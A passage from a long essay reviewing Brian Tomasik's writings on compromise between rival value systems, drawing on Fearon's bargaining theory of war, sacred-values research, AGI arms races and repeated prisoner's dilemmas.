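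War can break out even when the two sides agree about who would probably win. Suppose state A can seize part of the $100, and state B must then accept or fight. The odds are still even and war still costs A $20, but A knows only that war would cost B between $0 and $40, with every amount equally likely. If A takes $50, B never fights. If A takes $60, B fights when war would cost it less than $10, which is a quarter of the time. A then averages 0.25 × 30 + 0.75 × 60 = $52.50, the best it can get. So A rationally accepts a 25% risk of a war that leaves both sides worse off than a split they could have agreed on.

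Fearon's historical example is the 1904 war between Russia and Japan. Russian leaders thought they would almost certainly win, while the Japanese chief of staff gave Japan an even chance if it attacked at once. Japan had far better intelligence and knew how much its army had improved. But the Russians had no reason to believe Japanese claims of strength, and if the Japanese had explained how they planned to win, they might have ruined the plan.

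In *The Reasons for Wars*, a survey that Tomasik cites, Jackson and Morelli (2009) are more hopeful about cases in which a strong country can prove its strength. If it can hold a parade or test a weapon that a weak country could not, others will presume that any country that shows nothing is weak, and everyone can bargain with roughly accurate estimates of who would win. Animals that show off their size may be doing something similar. Tomasik suggested that such settlements might be common and that people mainly notice when they break down.

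Tomasik also hoped that very rational agents would have little trouble with disagreements about facts. He followed Robin Hanson in arguing that people whose starting assumptions differ only because of their genes and upbringing should move to a common set. A theorem of Robert Aumann's implies that they should then reach the same conclusions. This deals with honest disagreement, but Tomasik mentioned bluffing only in passing.

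He admitted to a mild form of bluffing himself, sometimes stating his views more strongly than he held them because other people did not move far enough towards him. In his example, Alice thinks the world has 180 countries and Bob thinks it has 210, while the right number is about 195. If Bob moves to 195 but Alice stays at 180, the average of their views falls to 187.5, so Bob does better to stick to 210. Rival factions, unlike Alice and Bob, may not both want the right answer.

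### Promises without a sheriff

Even with no secrets, two sides may be unable to trust each other. Fearon describes two gunslingers who would each most like to shoot the other in the back, but who both prefer peace to a gunfight. Without a sheriff, neither can credibly promise to leave the other alone. Repeated dealings support cooperation in many other settings, but they do not help here because the victim would be dead and unable to retaliate.

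Suppose that whoever attacks first in the $100 dispute wins three times out of four. A surprise attack is worth $75 − $20 = $55, and no split can give both sides that much. An even split would still be better for both than attacking at the same moment, which is worth $30 to each, but neither could trust the other to keep to the split. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies Fearon's account to states racing to build superintelligent AI, and argues that commitment problems like this one in particular create a significant risk of pre-emptive war.

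Fearon doubted that the advantage of striking first had alone caused many wars, and thought shifts in power mattered more. A state with a rising rival may attack now because it fears the peace terms it will have to accept later, even if it expects no invasion. In 1914 German leaders worried about Russia's growing army. Russia might have liked to promise restraint in the Balkans, but nothing would have held it to that promise once it was stronger.

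The same reasoning complicates Tomasik's reluctance to let the movement against wild-animal suffering settle with its opponents early. Opponents who expect the movement to grow have a reason to fight it while it is small, unless it can commit to keeping an agreement even after it becomes strong enough to reopen the terms.

Fearon also allowed for stakes that nobody can divide, such as a throne. He thought that states could usually avoid this problem by paying each other, linking several issues or drawing lots, as Mafia dons apparently did to allocate construction contracts. Powell (2006) argued that commitment problems are the real cause of wars over indivisible stakes. Jackson and Morelli explain this with a lottery that gives each side the same odds as the war, without the damage of fighting, but works only if the loser accepts the result. The lottery that could replace Tomasik's race between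 factions has the same weakness.

Jackson and Morelli add two causes to Fearon's three. Leaders may gain from a war while other people bear the costs, and coalitions can break up a deal among three or more parties, as Tomasik also recognised. The first cause may also help explain why nobody has taken up Ord's proposal, since the people who run a campaign could lose their jobs if it closed, no matter how much its donors would gain.

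Tomasik's essay deals with some of these causes better than others. The wildlife deal handles indivisible stakes well, because it replaces a yes-or-no question about ecosystems with many smaller ones about insects, large animals and robots. Agreement about facts, which Tomasik hoped for, would solve part of the information problem. Tomasik did not discuss leaders whose interests differ from their followers'. The essay's largest gap is commitment, which Jackson and Morelli consider probably the most pervasive reason why bargaining fails. Commitment problems also tend to produce longer wars. Fighting reveals who is stronger, so a war that began from ignorance can end in a settlement, but fighting does not make promises more reliable.

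Fearon's conditions don't predict which disputes will turn violent, since states nearly always have secrets and almost never have an outside authority to enforce their agreements. *War Is in the Error Term* argues that these conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, and that explaining why a particular war broke out is like explaining why a coin came up heads.

### Agents that would rather gamble

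Fearon's bargaining range depends on the assumption that neither side likes risk for its own sake. He compared a leader who does to a compulsive gambler, and suggested that leaders are generally not like this, with Hitler as a possible exception.

Tomasik described a value system that would rationally take such gambles. Its followers believe that the value of a happy brain grows with the square of its size. If *M* is all the matter within reach, a brain made from all of it is worth *M*². A 50% chance of getting everything is therefore worth *M*²/2, while half the matter for certain is worth only (*M*/2)² = *M*²/4, so these agents would rather gamble. Tomasik thought they were rare, but advised caution about the possibility.

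They could still accept some deals. A guaranteed share of about 71% would be as good to them as the gamble, because 0.71² is about 0.5. Two evenly matched factions of this kind can't both have 71%. But a rival that values matter in proportion to the square root of its quantity would accept anything over 25%, so a split of 72 to 28 would be better than the gamble for both.

Even two factions with quadratic values have no reason to race each other, because a coin toss gives them the same odds without using up matter. If the race would use up a tenth of the matter, the winner's brain would be worth 0.81*M*², so the race would have an expected value of 0.405*M*² for each side, compared with 0.5*M*² for the coin toss. Tomasik discussed these agents under the heading "Agents that prefer not to compromise", but they object only to dividing the matter. As before, the loser of the toss would have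 to accept the result.

### When payment makes things worse

People treat something as a sacred value when they refuse to trade it for any material benefit. Tomasik noted that offers of money seem to make such people less willing to compromise. In *Sacred bounds on rational resolution of violent political conflict*, Ginges, Atran and colleagues (2007) tested this with 601 Jewish settlers, 535 Palestinian refugees and 719 Palestinian students. Half the students identified with Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad.

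The researchers classed people as absolutists if they ruled out the relevant concession no matter how much their people would benefit. Absolutists made up 46% of the settlers, 54% of the students and roughly 80% of the refugees. Each participant then read one of three randomly assigned versions of a hypothetical peace deal. In the settlers' basic version, Israel would give up 99% of the West Bank and absorb no refugees. The second version added a billion dollars a year from the United States for 100 years. The third offered no money, but the Palestinians would give up their claim to a right of return, which is sacred to them. Since the basic deal already kept the refugees out of Israel, this concession was almost purely symbolic.

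As an economist would expect, the sweeteners made people who opposed the concession but did not hold the issue sacred less angry and less inclined to support violence. They made absolutists angrier and more supportive of violence. The symbolic concession had the opposite effect on absolutists, cutting the odds of intense anger and disgust among students by almost half, and intense support for violence among settlers by three quarters. Participants were no more confident that these deals would succeed, so the gesture itself seems to have made the difference.

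Although the deals were hypothetical and outrage is easy to express in a survey, the participants had homes and claims at stake in the real dispute, and the pattern appeared on both sides. *What Sustains Wars*, which reviews research on the will to fight, likewise warns that trying to buy off devoted adversaries could well backfire.

This is a problem for Fearon's account, because side payments were one of his main remedies for indivisible stakes. Tomasik concluded that compromise with such people needs more than one currency, because they may trade one sacred value for another. If some deep ecologists hold wilderness sacred, welfarists may offend them by offering stars and planets in exchange for it. The welfarists might do better to offer a painful concession of their own. It is hard to see what a strict negative utilitarian could offer, though, because she holds only the reduction of suffering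 sacred, and that is what she is bargaining for.

Two sides can also fail to reach a deal that both would welcome. *Revealing the zone of possible agreement between parties in conflict* reports surveys of Israelis and Palestinians in which both publics preferred 55 of 256 possible agreements to the status quo. Jackson and Morelli attribute much of the difficulty in this conflict to the many factions on each side, which turn an apparently two-sided negotiation into a many-sided one.

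### Treaties between galaxies

The Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes the Milky Way, is 110 million light-years across. Tomasik imagined its inhabitants holding a congress at the centre. Those in the most distant galaxies would send digital copies of their representatives by radio, which would take 55 million years, and the decisions would take as long to return. If the congress had 10¹² years before dark energy pulled the supercluster apart, it could complete about 10¹²/10⁸ = 10,000 rounds, though the expansion of space might reduce that number.

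The signals would also need relays. By Tomasik's figures, a 22-terawatt transmission can be detected about 720 light-years away, so a message from the edge would need some 76,000 of them. He suggested that purpose-built probes might serve as the relays.

Ten thousand rounds leave plenty of time to negotiate, but a galaxy that breaks the agreement can act unchecked for tens of millions of years before anyone can respond. Jackson and Morelli point out that slow communication also hindered bargaining during the crusades, when armies could be months away from the leaders who had sent them.

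Checking on the other galaxies would be just as hard. The congress could send inspectors, but Tomasik asked what would stop the locals from destroying them. He preferred to have every faction in every galaxy, in proportion to its power, so that each could keep the others in check. This is close to what Jackson and Morelli call a self-enforcing agreement, one that lasts because nobody expects to gain by attacking. But if the welfarists in one galaxy lost a local war, their allies elsewhere might never find out, and might be unable to help if they did.

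Tomasik therefore thought a deal would be easiest to make before the first self-replicating probes left Earth. The factions could each take a different region of space, or agree on a single mixture of what they wanted and send it everywhere. With a single mixture, no faction could cheat by settling more than its share.

Either plan depends on digital minds keeping their original goals for billions of years while they learn and change. Tomasik thought this would be very hard, and that galaxies out of contact might develop different values and eventually come into conflict. The PDF edition lacks this caveat, so he probably added it in a later revision. The caveat seriously weakens the proposal, because a deal made at the start has no provision for disagreements that arise later.

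An agreement within the Milky Way would be much easier, because each round would take only 100,000 years. Tomasik argued that this would still be compromise on a cosmic scale, since the supercluster has only about a thousand times as many stars. But for someone who cares equally about every sufferer, an agreement limited to the galaxy could leave out 99.9% of the suffering.

### A winner with no opponent

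Any agreement is hardest to sustain when one faction has won the AGI race and controls everything within reach. Tomasik called for urgent research on how to make compromise work in this case, but he did not give the winner any reason to keep its word.

How much this matters depends on what the deal requires while the race is still on. Suppose that the ecologists and welfarists have even odds, and agree that whoever wins will carry out the compromise worth 60 to each. A winner who breaks the agreement gets 100 instead. If each side would keep its word with probability *q*, each expects

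60*q* + 50(1 − *q*),

which is never worse than the 50 it expects from an ordinary race. An unreliable promise does no harm if both sides are equally unreliable and both keep racing. But if the welfarists would always keep their word and the ecologists never would, the welfarists expect 30 and the ecologists 80. And if the welfarists have to drop out of the race in return for the promise, they expect only 60*q*, so they should refuse unless they are more than five-sixths sure that the ecologists will honour it.

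Repeated dealings cannot make the winner keep its word, because the loser can no longer retaliate. Reputation matters only if there are outsiders to judge the winner, and the only ones Tomasik mentions are aliens it might meet one day. Conscience might help, because a winner that saw the compromise as right in itself would keep it without being forced to. But its opponents would have to recognise such a faction beforehand, and a ruthless faction would have good reason to pretend to be one.

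A better solution might be to build the terms into the AGI before anyone switches it on. Both sides would have to be able to inspect its goals, and the goals would have to last. Forethought suggests that superintelligence could make "iron-clad contracts" possible, so that the parties would not have to trust each other. They would need that technology while each could still walk away, however, because a faction that already controls the only superintelligence gains nothing by signing. (Oesterheld's 2017 proposal looks instead for a reason to cooperate that does not depend on anyone checking.)

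### Threats

Iron-clad contracts would also make threats more credible. Jackson and Morelli mention a line of work in bargaining theory, going back to Nash, in which the ability to commit causes conflict. If two factions each bind their AI to accept no less than 60% of the planets, they will fight, even if both would have accepted half.

Tomasik's essay does not discuss threats made to extract concessions. Forethought warns that if bad things weigh more than good ones, carrying out threats could destroy most of the value of the future even if it takes only a small fraction of resources. People with good values may also be less willing to make threats, so they could lose most of their resources to extortion even if nobody carries out a threat. Forethought doubts that all parties would accept a legal system that reliably prevented such threats.

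Tomasik's comparison of suffering with pollution shows how an offer to trade can invite extortion. Suppose suffering reducers offer five stars to any faction that agrees not to run a painful algorithm. A faction that would gain three stars' worth of efficiency from the algorithm will accept, and both sides benefit. But a faction with no use for the algorithm can claim it was about to run it, and collect five stars without giving anything up. The suffering reducers would like to compensate only the genuine user, but both factions have the same reason to say they need the algorithm.

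Suffering reducers could refuse to make concessions to anyone, but they would then lose the honest trade as well. Fearon notes that states sometimes fight wars so that others will not expect concessions from them, and Jackson and Morelli say that a bargainer can benefit if others know an unfair offer will make her angry enough to walk away. A reputation for never conceding might discourage threats in the same way. But if someone makes a threat anyway and means it, a suffering reducer who sticks to the policy has to let the suffering happen.

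## 2013 to 2014: promoting compromise as a way to reduce suffering

A faction that expects its opponents to break their promises can try to change what those opponents want. This is the first idea in Tomasik's *Possible Ways to Promote Compromise*, a list he wrote in autumn 2013 of causes that people who want to reduce suffering might work on. The other entries range from student exchanges and machine translation to world government. Hardly any were new. Because so many people already work for peace and dialogue, Tomasik expected few of these causes to be unusually effective to work on, but he also thought they were fairly safe choices.

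### Blending values instead of signing contracts

Suppose someone persuades deep ecologists and animal welfarists to look at wildlife from each other's side, until everyone cares equally about ecosystems and animal suffering. Tomasik argued that they would then choose roughly the policies that two equally strong factions would have reached by bargaining. Both sides should therefore welcome the persuasion, even by the values they hold now.

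The earlier example of the insects and the large animals supports this when the factions are equally strong. Removing the insects is worth 80 points to the welfarists and costs the ecologists 30, so a person who gives each view half weight scores it at 40 − 15 = 25 and goes ahead. Removing the large animals scores 10 − 35 = −25, so she leaves them alone. The outcome is (80, 70), the same as under the deal. It also no longer matters who wins the race to build AGI, since either winner would want to do the same thing.

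Tomasik compared this with emotions, which he thought had evolved as a way of making commitments. Anger commits people to retaliate even when doing so harms them, and romantic love commits them to look after a partner. A moral sentiment in favour of compromise is cruder than a well-designed contract, but it needs no institution to enforce it into the far future. His historical example was religious tolerance, which may have spread partly because Europe's religious wars had been so destructive. He thought formal treaties such as the Peace of Westphalia had helped as well.

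His one condition was that the blend should roughly match the balance of power. If only the welfarists softened their values, they would lose by it. With even odds, they would win the race half the time and then remove only the insects, and they would get nothing the other half. By their original standards, they would expect 40 points instead of 50, while the ecologists would expect 85.

But a blend that matches the balance of power can still be unacceptable to the weaker side. With odds of 20 to 80, removing the insects scores 0.2 × 80 − 0.8 × 30 = −8, so people with the blended values would leave every animal in place. The welfarists would get 0, although a fight was worth 20 to them. A contract could instead remove half the insects, which gives (40, 85) and is better than fighting for both sides. Someone who simply adds up weighted scores would never choose to remove only half. Real people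 are seldom so strict, and someone who cares a little about suffering might insist on removing some insects, but a small minority still has good reason to be wary of blending values.

When nobody can tell which view people will prefer after hearing both, each side may accept the risk, and may even expect to gain because its own view seems obviously sensible to it. Some religious groups discourage close ties with outsiders because they expect to lose members that way. Tomasik had some sympathy with them, and wrote that an altruist is right to worry about marrying someone who spends all his money on expensive cars and tropical cruises.

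He also asked whether beliefs about the nature of morality make people more willing to compromise. Moral realists, who think some moral claims are true whatever anyone wants, have often persecuted people who disagreed. But a modest realist treats disagreement as evidence that she may be wrong. Anti-realists may sympathize with people whose brains happen to work differently, or they may decide that they might as well push for their own values. Tomasik thought realism was confused, but he didn't want to campaign against it, because people who gave it up might feel free to retreat into separate moral camps.

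### Making defection visible

Tomasik's second main proposal, transparency, can change what people do without changing their values. Suppose the neighbours with the blocked ditch live on a street that keeps a record of who worked. If an idler with a bad mark loses favours worth more than the 1 point gained by idling, both neighbours will work. If idlers have only a one in four chance of getting caught, the lost favours have to be worth more than 4 points.

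Websites such as Slashdot and Quora already gave users reputation scores, and the writer David Brin had suggested that digital glasses might one day display such scores in the street. Tomasik saw the danger to privacy. He liked Brin's idea of "sousveillance", in which citizens watch the people who watch them, and he hoped that society would stop making a fuss about harmless private behaviour. That hope seems optimistic, because a system that punishes broken promises can just as easily punish unpopular opinions, and people with unusual moral views have more to fear from this than most.

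He thought openness probably mattered even more between governments. The economist Thomas Schelling had reported the physicist Leó Szilárd's paradox that a country might want to give foreign spies immunity, because they may be the only people who can convince the enemy that the country is not preparing a surprise attack. Spies could therefore ease the problem of bluffing that Fearon described.

Knowing more about a rival can also increase the risk of disaster. *Racing to the precipice* models several teams that compete to build the first AI and can skimp on safety to get ahead. More teams and more enmity between them can increase the danger, but it also rises as the teams learn more about each other. One likely reason is that a team that knows it is slightly behind has a lot to gain from taking fewer precautions. Transparency therefore looks most useful once the rivals have an agreement that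 needs monitoring.

How much monitoring can achieve depends on what the parties want. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side would race even if it knew the other had stopped, so inspections must be backed by penalties. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that a race between states to build superintelligence is a trust dilemma, in which each side would rather hold back as long as the other does. They reason that states care most about survival, and that racing brings a serious risk of a great-power war or of losing control of the AI. If they are right, reliable inspection might be enough without penalties.

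Reliable inspection may be very hard to arrange, though. Tomasik posted an early version of his essay on AI arms races, *International cooperation vs. AI arms race*, to LessWrong, a forum for discussing rationality and AI. James Miller replied with passages from his book *Singularity Rising*. In one, an American president considers letting the US and China monitor each other's programmes, then realises that each country would build a fake one for the other to watch. Another reader pointed out that a secret project might need only a few programmers in a few rooms. Tomasik agreed that limits on AI would be much harder to verify than limits on nuclear weapons. He mentioned Shulman's suggestion of lie detection, but wasn't sure governments would tolerate it even with the galaxy at stake.

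### Democracy, trade and a world government

Tomasik valued democracy as a working example of compromise. People who dislike a government can campaign against it instead of rebelling. Elected leaders also have more reason than autocrats to provide public goods, including peace. But democracy depends on people trusting that others will respect election results, so it is hard to establish where people most need a way to make promises credible.

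Trade makes countries depend on each other, and Tomasik thought it also makes people more sympathetic to foreigners. The historian Margaret MacMillan has argued that globalisation can provoke nationalism, and may have done so before the First World War. Tomasik guessed that any such effect was temporary. The evidence on personal contact is more systematic. A meta-analysis of 515 studies found a correlation of 0.2 to 0.3 between contact across groups and the absence of conflict, so contact accounts for at most 9% of the variation. Tomasik liked one scheme that brought together young scholars and policymakers from India and Pakistan in the 1990s, until visa problems ended it.

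In the long run he hoped for a world government, which would be the sheriff that Fearon's gunslingers lacked. But people would also compete to control it, since whoever did might have nearly as much power as the winner of an AGI race. Until then, he favored the advice of Robert Keohane, a scholar of international relations, that states should agree on clear rules and penalties, monitor each other, and assure each other that their dealings will continue. Keohane also advised them to keep standing institutions so that they don't have to start every negotiation from scratch.

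### Slowing the race to AGI

AGI was the main reason for suffering reducers to want all this. A team racing to build it will choose whatever design wins, and is unlikely to spend time on safeguards against suffering subroutines. In *International Cooperation vs. AI Arms Race*, first written in December 2013, Tomasik guessed that governments would build the first AGI or at least control it, because no competent military would leave such a powerful technology in private hands for long. In 2026 private companies still build the most advanced systems. Six of them signed an accord with President Trump on internal controls and audits, which *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes as voluntary. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, they agreed in December to hire external auditors by the end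 of the year, which gives the government some oversight but nothing like control.

The guess affected his strategy. Tomasik thought an arms race between states could easily be less bad than one between private developers, because two governments deal with each other repeatedly and can sign treaties, while a dozen developers might find it impossible to coordinate. But the history of arms control was discouraging. Ted Greenwood concluded in 1986 that no agreement had ever stopped the United States from developing a technology that it wanted and could build at the time. Tomasik placed the most hope in global unification. He also pointed out that enough moral tolerance would remove the reason for a race, because neither Americans nor Chinese would care which of them won.

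A friend worried that talk of an arms race might start one, so Tomasik consulted people privately before posting the essay. He decided that the basic idea was already in popular films, and that governments that thought about the problem decades ahead would be less likely to panic. If the subject proved too dangerous to discuss, he could still promote international cooperation on other grounds.

*Differential Intellectual Progress as a Positive-Sum Project*, from October 2013, applies the same concern to knowledge in general. Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon had coined the term "differential intellectual progress" for prioritising work that reduces risks over work that increases them. Tomasik wanted wisdom to grow faster than technological power. He argued that if people in the Middle Ages had been about to build AGI, they would have made worse decisions than we would, because they had cruder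 institutions and less philosophy to draw on. So he favoured the social sciences and philosophy, and thought that speeding up computer hardware or artificial consciousness was probably harmful.

He could not decide whether economic growth was good on balance, because it promotes trade and democracy but also brings new technology sooner. He also did not want only the thoughtful people to slow down, since the reckless would then win. As practical advice, he said that if he had a cousin choosing between electrical engineering and a mixture of physics and philosophy, he would push slightly harder for the mixture.

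### What a year of this work might achieve

In January 2014 Tomasik tried to quantify the benefits. *A Lower Bound on the Importance of Promoting Cooperation* is a Fermi estimate, a calculation that multiplies rough guesses to get an order of magnitude. It considers one possible future, in which two superpowers race to build AGI and one cares slightly more about suffering than the other. If that country's values controlled the future, there would be an amount *X* of suffering, and if its rival's did, 1.02*X*. If each is equally likely to win, the expected amount is 1.01*X*. Tomasik supposed that a compromise would lower this to 1.009*X*, a reduction of about one part in a thousand.

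The other factors reduce that saving. Tomasik deliberately set them lower than his actual estimates, and each probability assumes that the earlier steps have happened.

| Assumption | Factor |
|---|---|
| Nothing other than AI wipes out humanity in the next few centuries | 40% |
| Humanity develops AGI in that time | 20% |
| The AGI has human values | 5% |
| Those values last indefinitely | 5% |
| Nations compete to build it first | 10% |
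| A huge effort would turn the competition into a compromise | 10% |
| One person-year's share of that effort | 10⁻¹⁰ |
| Suffering that the compromise averts | 1/1000 |
| The difference between the two countries' policies would have been permanent | 10% |
| Chance that the work helps, minus the chance that it harms | 0.3 |

The huge effort consists of 1% of the world's 5 billion workers, or 50 million people, promoting cooperation for 200 years. That is 10 billion person-years, and Tomasik assumed that each contributes equally to the chance of success. Multiplying all the factors gives 6 × 10⁻²¹, the fraction of future suffering that one person-year of work averts.

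He then estimated how much suffering could be averted. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had calculated that the Virgo Supercluster could support 10³⁸ human lives at a time for 10¹⁰ years, or 10⁴⁸ years of experience. Tomasik assumed that a fraction of 10⁻⁵ would be suffering, and gave colonisation on this scale a probability of 10⁻⁸. He multiplied by another 10⁻¹⁰ as an anthropic discount, because it seems so unlikely that anyone alive today is among the few people who can influence so many others. That leaves 10²⁵ years of suffering.

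Multiplying the two results gives 60,000 suffering-years averted per year of work, or 30 per hour. At a salary of $150,000, high enough to attract talented people who would otherwise do nothing altruistic, a dollar averts about 150 days of suffering.

Changing the anthropic discount from 10⁻¹⁰ to 10⁻⁵ raises the result to 6 billion suffering-years per year of work, or 40,000 per dollar. Both discounts are guesses unrelated to cooperation.

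The last factor in the table is more troubling, because it determines whether the work does any good. Tomasik gave efforts to promote cooperation a 65% chance of helping and a 35% chance of doing equal harm, for instance by upsetting a stable nuclear deterrent. If *p* is the chance of helping, a year of work averts 200,000 × (2*p* − 1) suffering-years. That is 4,000 at 51% and zero at 50%, while at 45% each year of work adds 20,000 suffering-years. The figure is therefore a lower bound only for someone already confident that the work helps, even if the other guesses are cautious.

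The estimate also treats the chance of space colonisation as fixed. By its figures, the full 10 billion person-years would avert about 6 parts in 100 billion of future suffering. If the same effort raised the probability of colonisation by one part in a billion, it would add more suffering than it prevented. Tomasik knew of the problem, and wrote in his catalogue that surveillance and stronger governments would probably make colonisation more likely by preventing catastrophes. The comparison is a little unfair because he made the benefit small on purpose, but a low figure for one benefit can't be a lower bound on the work's total value.

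Tomasik did not want anyone to quote the result beside ordinary cost-effectiveness figures for charities, because his settings were "so noisy and arbitrary". Most of the effects of promoting cooperation probably lie in futures that he left out. He also noted that if physics allowed infinite computation, the same method would imply that every second of work prevents infinite suffering. He doubted that cooperation would rank first on such estimates. He favored it mainly because it would leave later generations better able to deal with sources of suffering that nobody has thought of yet. A stable society would also be more likely to pass laws protecting sentient machines.

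A severe enough anthropic discount could cancel the extra importance of the far future. If a long future matters *N* times as much as a short one but is *N* times less likely, work on either has the same expected value, say 1. Tomasik suggested starting with the long future. If altruists learned halfway through that the future would be short, they could switch to short-term work and still gain 0.5, for an expected total of about 1.5. But altruists who started with short-term work could also switch. They would gain the full 1 if the future was short, and if they still had a fraction *f* of their influence over a long future at the halfway point, their expected total would be about 1 + *f*. Tomasik's order is better only if waiting would lose more than half of that influence, or if people doing short-term work would not learn enough to switch. He expected those who began with the long term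 to be wiser by then.

### Catastrophes, and the change of mind in 2015

In his essay on catastrophic risks, Tomasik also supported preventing wars and pandemics, mainly because of what a disaster would do to the survivors' politics. He thought AGI was the only known technology highly likely to cause extinction. In a 2008 survey, the median respondent gave nuclear wars a 30% chance of killing more than a million people and a 1% chance of causing extinction.

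Disasters disrupt societies and make war more likely, and war speeds up dangerous technology. The Manhattan Project came out of the Second World War, and Pakistan's nuclear programme followed the harsh treaty that ended its 1971 war with India. Tomasik expected countries in a hostile world to race for AGI in the same way, and guessed that the resulting future might be 10% to 1,000% worse than one with slow, careful development. He also thought that present-day society was remarkably humane by historical standards, so rebuilding it from ruins would be risky.

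He also looked for effects in the other direction. A shared danger can unite enemies, as in the 1954 Robbers Cave study, where two hostile groups of campers made peace once they had to solve a problem together. He called this possibility extremely speculative.

A strict negative utilitarian has to set the danger of a race against the fact that an extinct humanity cannot spread suffering through space. Let *e* be the chance that a given kind of catastrophe causes extinction, and *k* the proportion by which it increases future suffering if people survive. Leaving aside the chance that another species would take humanity's place, which Tomasik put at perhaps 10%, preventing the catastrophe reduces expected suffering only if

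(1 − *e*)*k* > *e*.

The survey's medians imply that about one in thirty nuclear conflicts that kill over a million people would cause extinction, so *k* has to exceed 3.4%. For engineered pandemics the ratio is two in thirty, so *k* has to exceed 7.1%. If either disaster would make an AGI race 10 percentage points more likely, and a race would make the future 50% worse, then *k* is about 5%. That is enough to justify preventing nuclear war on these grounds, but not enough to justify preventing engineered pandemics.

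Tomasik gave much the same reason in his note of 20 July 2015, when he withdrew his support for reducing extinction risks other than those from AGI. He wrote that some risks, such as malicious biotechnology, had a substantial chance of causing complete extinction relative to their chance of causing only mayhem and conflict. He treated AGI separately because an AGI that wiped out humanity would probably colonise space and spread suffering there anyway.

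The note withdrew the convenient claim that suffering reducers, for their own reasons, should want to prevent the same disasters as everyone else. That claim had rested on guesses about *e* and *k*, and a modest change in either could overturn it. The note did not withdraw the claim that wars and races make compromise harder.

The original argument did not cover disaster shelters, which do nothing to prevent the chaos after a catastrophe but make it more likely that humanity survives to colonise space. Tomasik used them in *Differential Intellectual Progress* to show how an apparent gain for everyone can hurt a minority. If ten people work for shelters and one works against them, the net effort in favour is nine. If better education then multiplies both groups by a hundred, the net effort rises to 900, and the outcome is worse by the minority's standards even though the minority has grown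 too.

Tomasik's rule against causing harm was firmer. He wrote that suffering reducers should never support catastrophes, even if catastrophes improved the far future, because so many other people care deeply about preventing them. He thought suffering reducers should look for improvements that everyone could accept, and should probably still oppose catastrophes when doing so takes very few resources. The rule does not depend on *e* or *k*, and he left it in place in 2015. A strict negative utilitarian who followed his advice after that would neither fund nor obstruct pandemic prevention.

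## 2014: reasons to be nice to other value systems

Tomasik's 2013 essays dealt mainly with bargains, in which each side knows what it will get. In the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Reasons to Be Nice to Other Value Systems* (2014), he turned to the far more common situations in which nobody has agreed to anything. For example, when a suffering reducer does not interfere with pandemic prevention, the people who work on it have promised her nothing in return and may never hear of her restraint.

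Tomasik's rule is to help groups with other values when this requires little sacrifice and benefits them a lot, and to forgo small gains that would seriously harm them. The rule applies more strongly the more powerful the other group is, and no longer applies if that group defects. Tomasik meant it even for people who give other groups' values no weight, and he applied it to supporters and critics of space colonisation. He described his arguments for it as individually weak. The institute's PDF edition, Tomasik (2015), dates from 29 August 2015. The web page, last updated in October 2017, also has a section by Oesterheld on superrationality.

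### A fair for two text editors

Emacs and Vi are rival text editors. In Tomasik's example, a university holds an effective altruism fair where a club for each editor has a booth. Each club thinks the other's editor is harmful, so it counts a signup to the rival's mailing list as minus half a signup to its own. An hour of general work, such as publicity or refreshments, brings 10 signups to each club. An hour on a club's own booth brings it 15 signups and the other club none.

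Suppose each club has one hour to spend. The Emacs club values an hour of general work at 10 − 5 = 5 and an hour on its booth at 15, so it works on its booth. The Vi club makes the same calculation.

| Emacs club | Vi club | Signups (Emacs, Vi) | Payoffs (Emacs, Vi) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helps with the fair | Helps with the fair | 20, 20 | 10, 10 |
| Helps with the fair | Works on its booth | 10, 25 | −2.5, 20 |
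| Works on its booth | Helps with the fair | 25, 10 | 20, −2.5 |
| Works on its booth | Works on its booth | 15, 15 | 7.5, 7.5 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. Whatever the other club does, a club gains 10 by working on its booth rather than the fair, but if both work on their booths, each ends up with 7.5 instead of 10. The comparison of 15 with 5 is correct, but it counts only what a club's own hour does for it. The rival's hour is worth 5 to the club if the rival helps with the fair and −7.5 if the rival works on its booth. So each club gains 10 by looking after itself and loses 12.5 when the other does the same. Ordinary cost-effectiveness reasoning works for choosing between two ways to distribute bed nets because no rival is making the same calculation.

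The clubs would face a dilemma even if they didn't dislike each other, but dislike reduces what they can gain by cooperating. Suppose each club subtracts a fraction *h* of a signup for every rival signup. Each then gets 20(1 − *h*) if both help and 15(1 − *h*) if neither does, so cooperating gains each club 5(1 − *h*). This gain is 5 without hostility and 2.5 in Tomasik's example. If each club minds a rival signup as much as it values one of its own, they gain nothing by cooperating.

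### When the fair comes round again

Tomasik's main answer to the booth argument is that there may be another fair next year. Suppose each club helps until the other fails to, and from then on works only on its own booth. Axelrod (1984), in *The Evolution of Cooperation*, calls this strategy permanent retaliation. Let *w* be the weight of next year's fair relative to this year's. It is less than 1, because people care less about distant results and because the clubs may not meet again.

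If both clubs always help, each gets 10 a year, worth 10/(1 − *w*) in total. A club that defects gets 20 once and 7.5 in every later year. Helping is at least as good if

10/(1 − *w*) ≥ 20 + 7.5*w*/(1 − *w*),

which simplifies to *w* ≥ 0.8. The defector gains 10 now and loses 2.5 in each later year, and at *w* = 0.8 all the later years together count as much as four present ones. If the clubs cared equally about every year but had a one in four chance of never meeting again, *w* would be 0.75 and both would do better to defect.

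Without hostility, the threshold would be 0.5. It rises towards 1 as *h* increases, so the groups that most dislike each other's aims need the most durable relationship. They also need to be unsure when it will end. If both clubs know that the fair will run for exactly five years, neither has a selfish reason to help in the fifth. Neither can then credibly promise to reward help given in the fourth, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier year.

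According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997), Nash pointed out in comments on a 1950 experiment that permanent retaliation could sustain cooperation in a game with no fixed end. But a high enough *w* makes cooperation possible without guaranteeing it. Two clubs that each expect the other not to help can also stay at their booths for ever, because neither would gain by being the only one to help.

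Laboratory evidence suggests this is a serious problem. Dal Bó and Fréchette (2016), in *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, pooled experiments from 15 papers with 2,415 participants. By their seventh game, 49% of players opened with cooperation when the payoffs and the chance of another round could sustain it, compared with 14% when they could not. Players also risk meeting a partner who always defects. If the Emacs club thinks the Vi club is equally likely to always defect or to use permanent retaliation, helping is worthwhile only if *w* is at least 8/9 (about 0.89). Even meeting this stricter condition does not guarantee cooperation. In the one set of games with a 95% chance of another round, only 60% of players opened by cooperating, although defection was less tempting than at the fair.

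### Axelrod's tournaments

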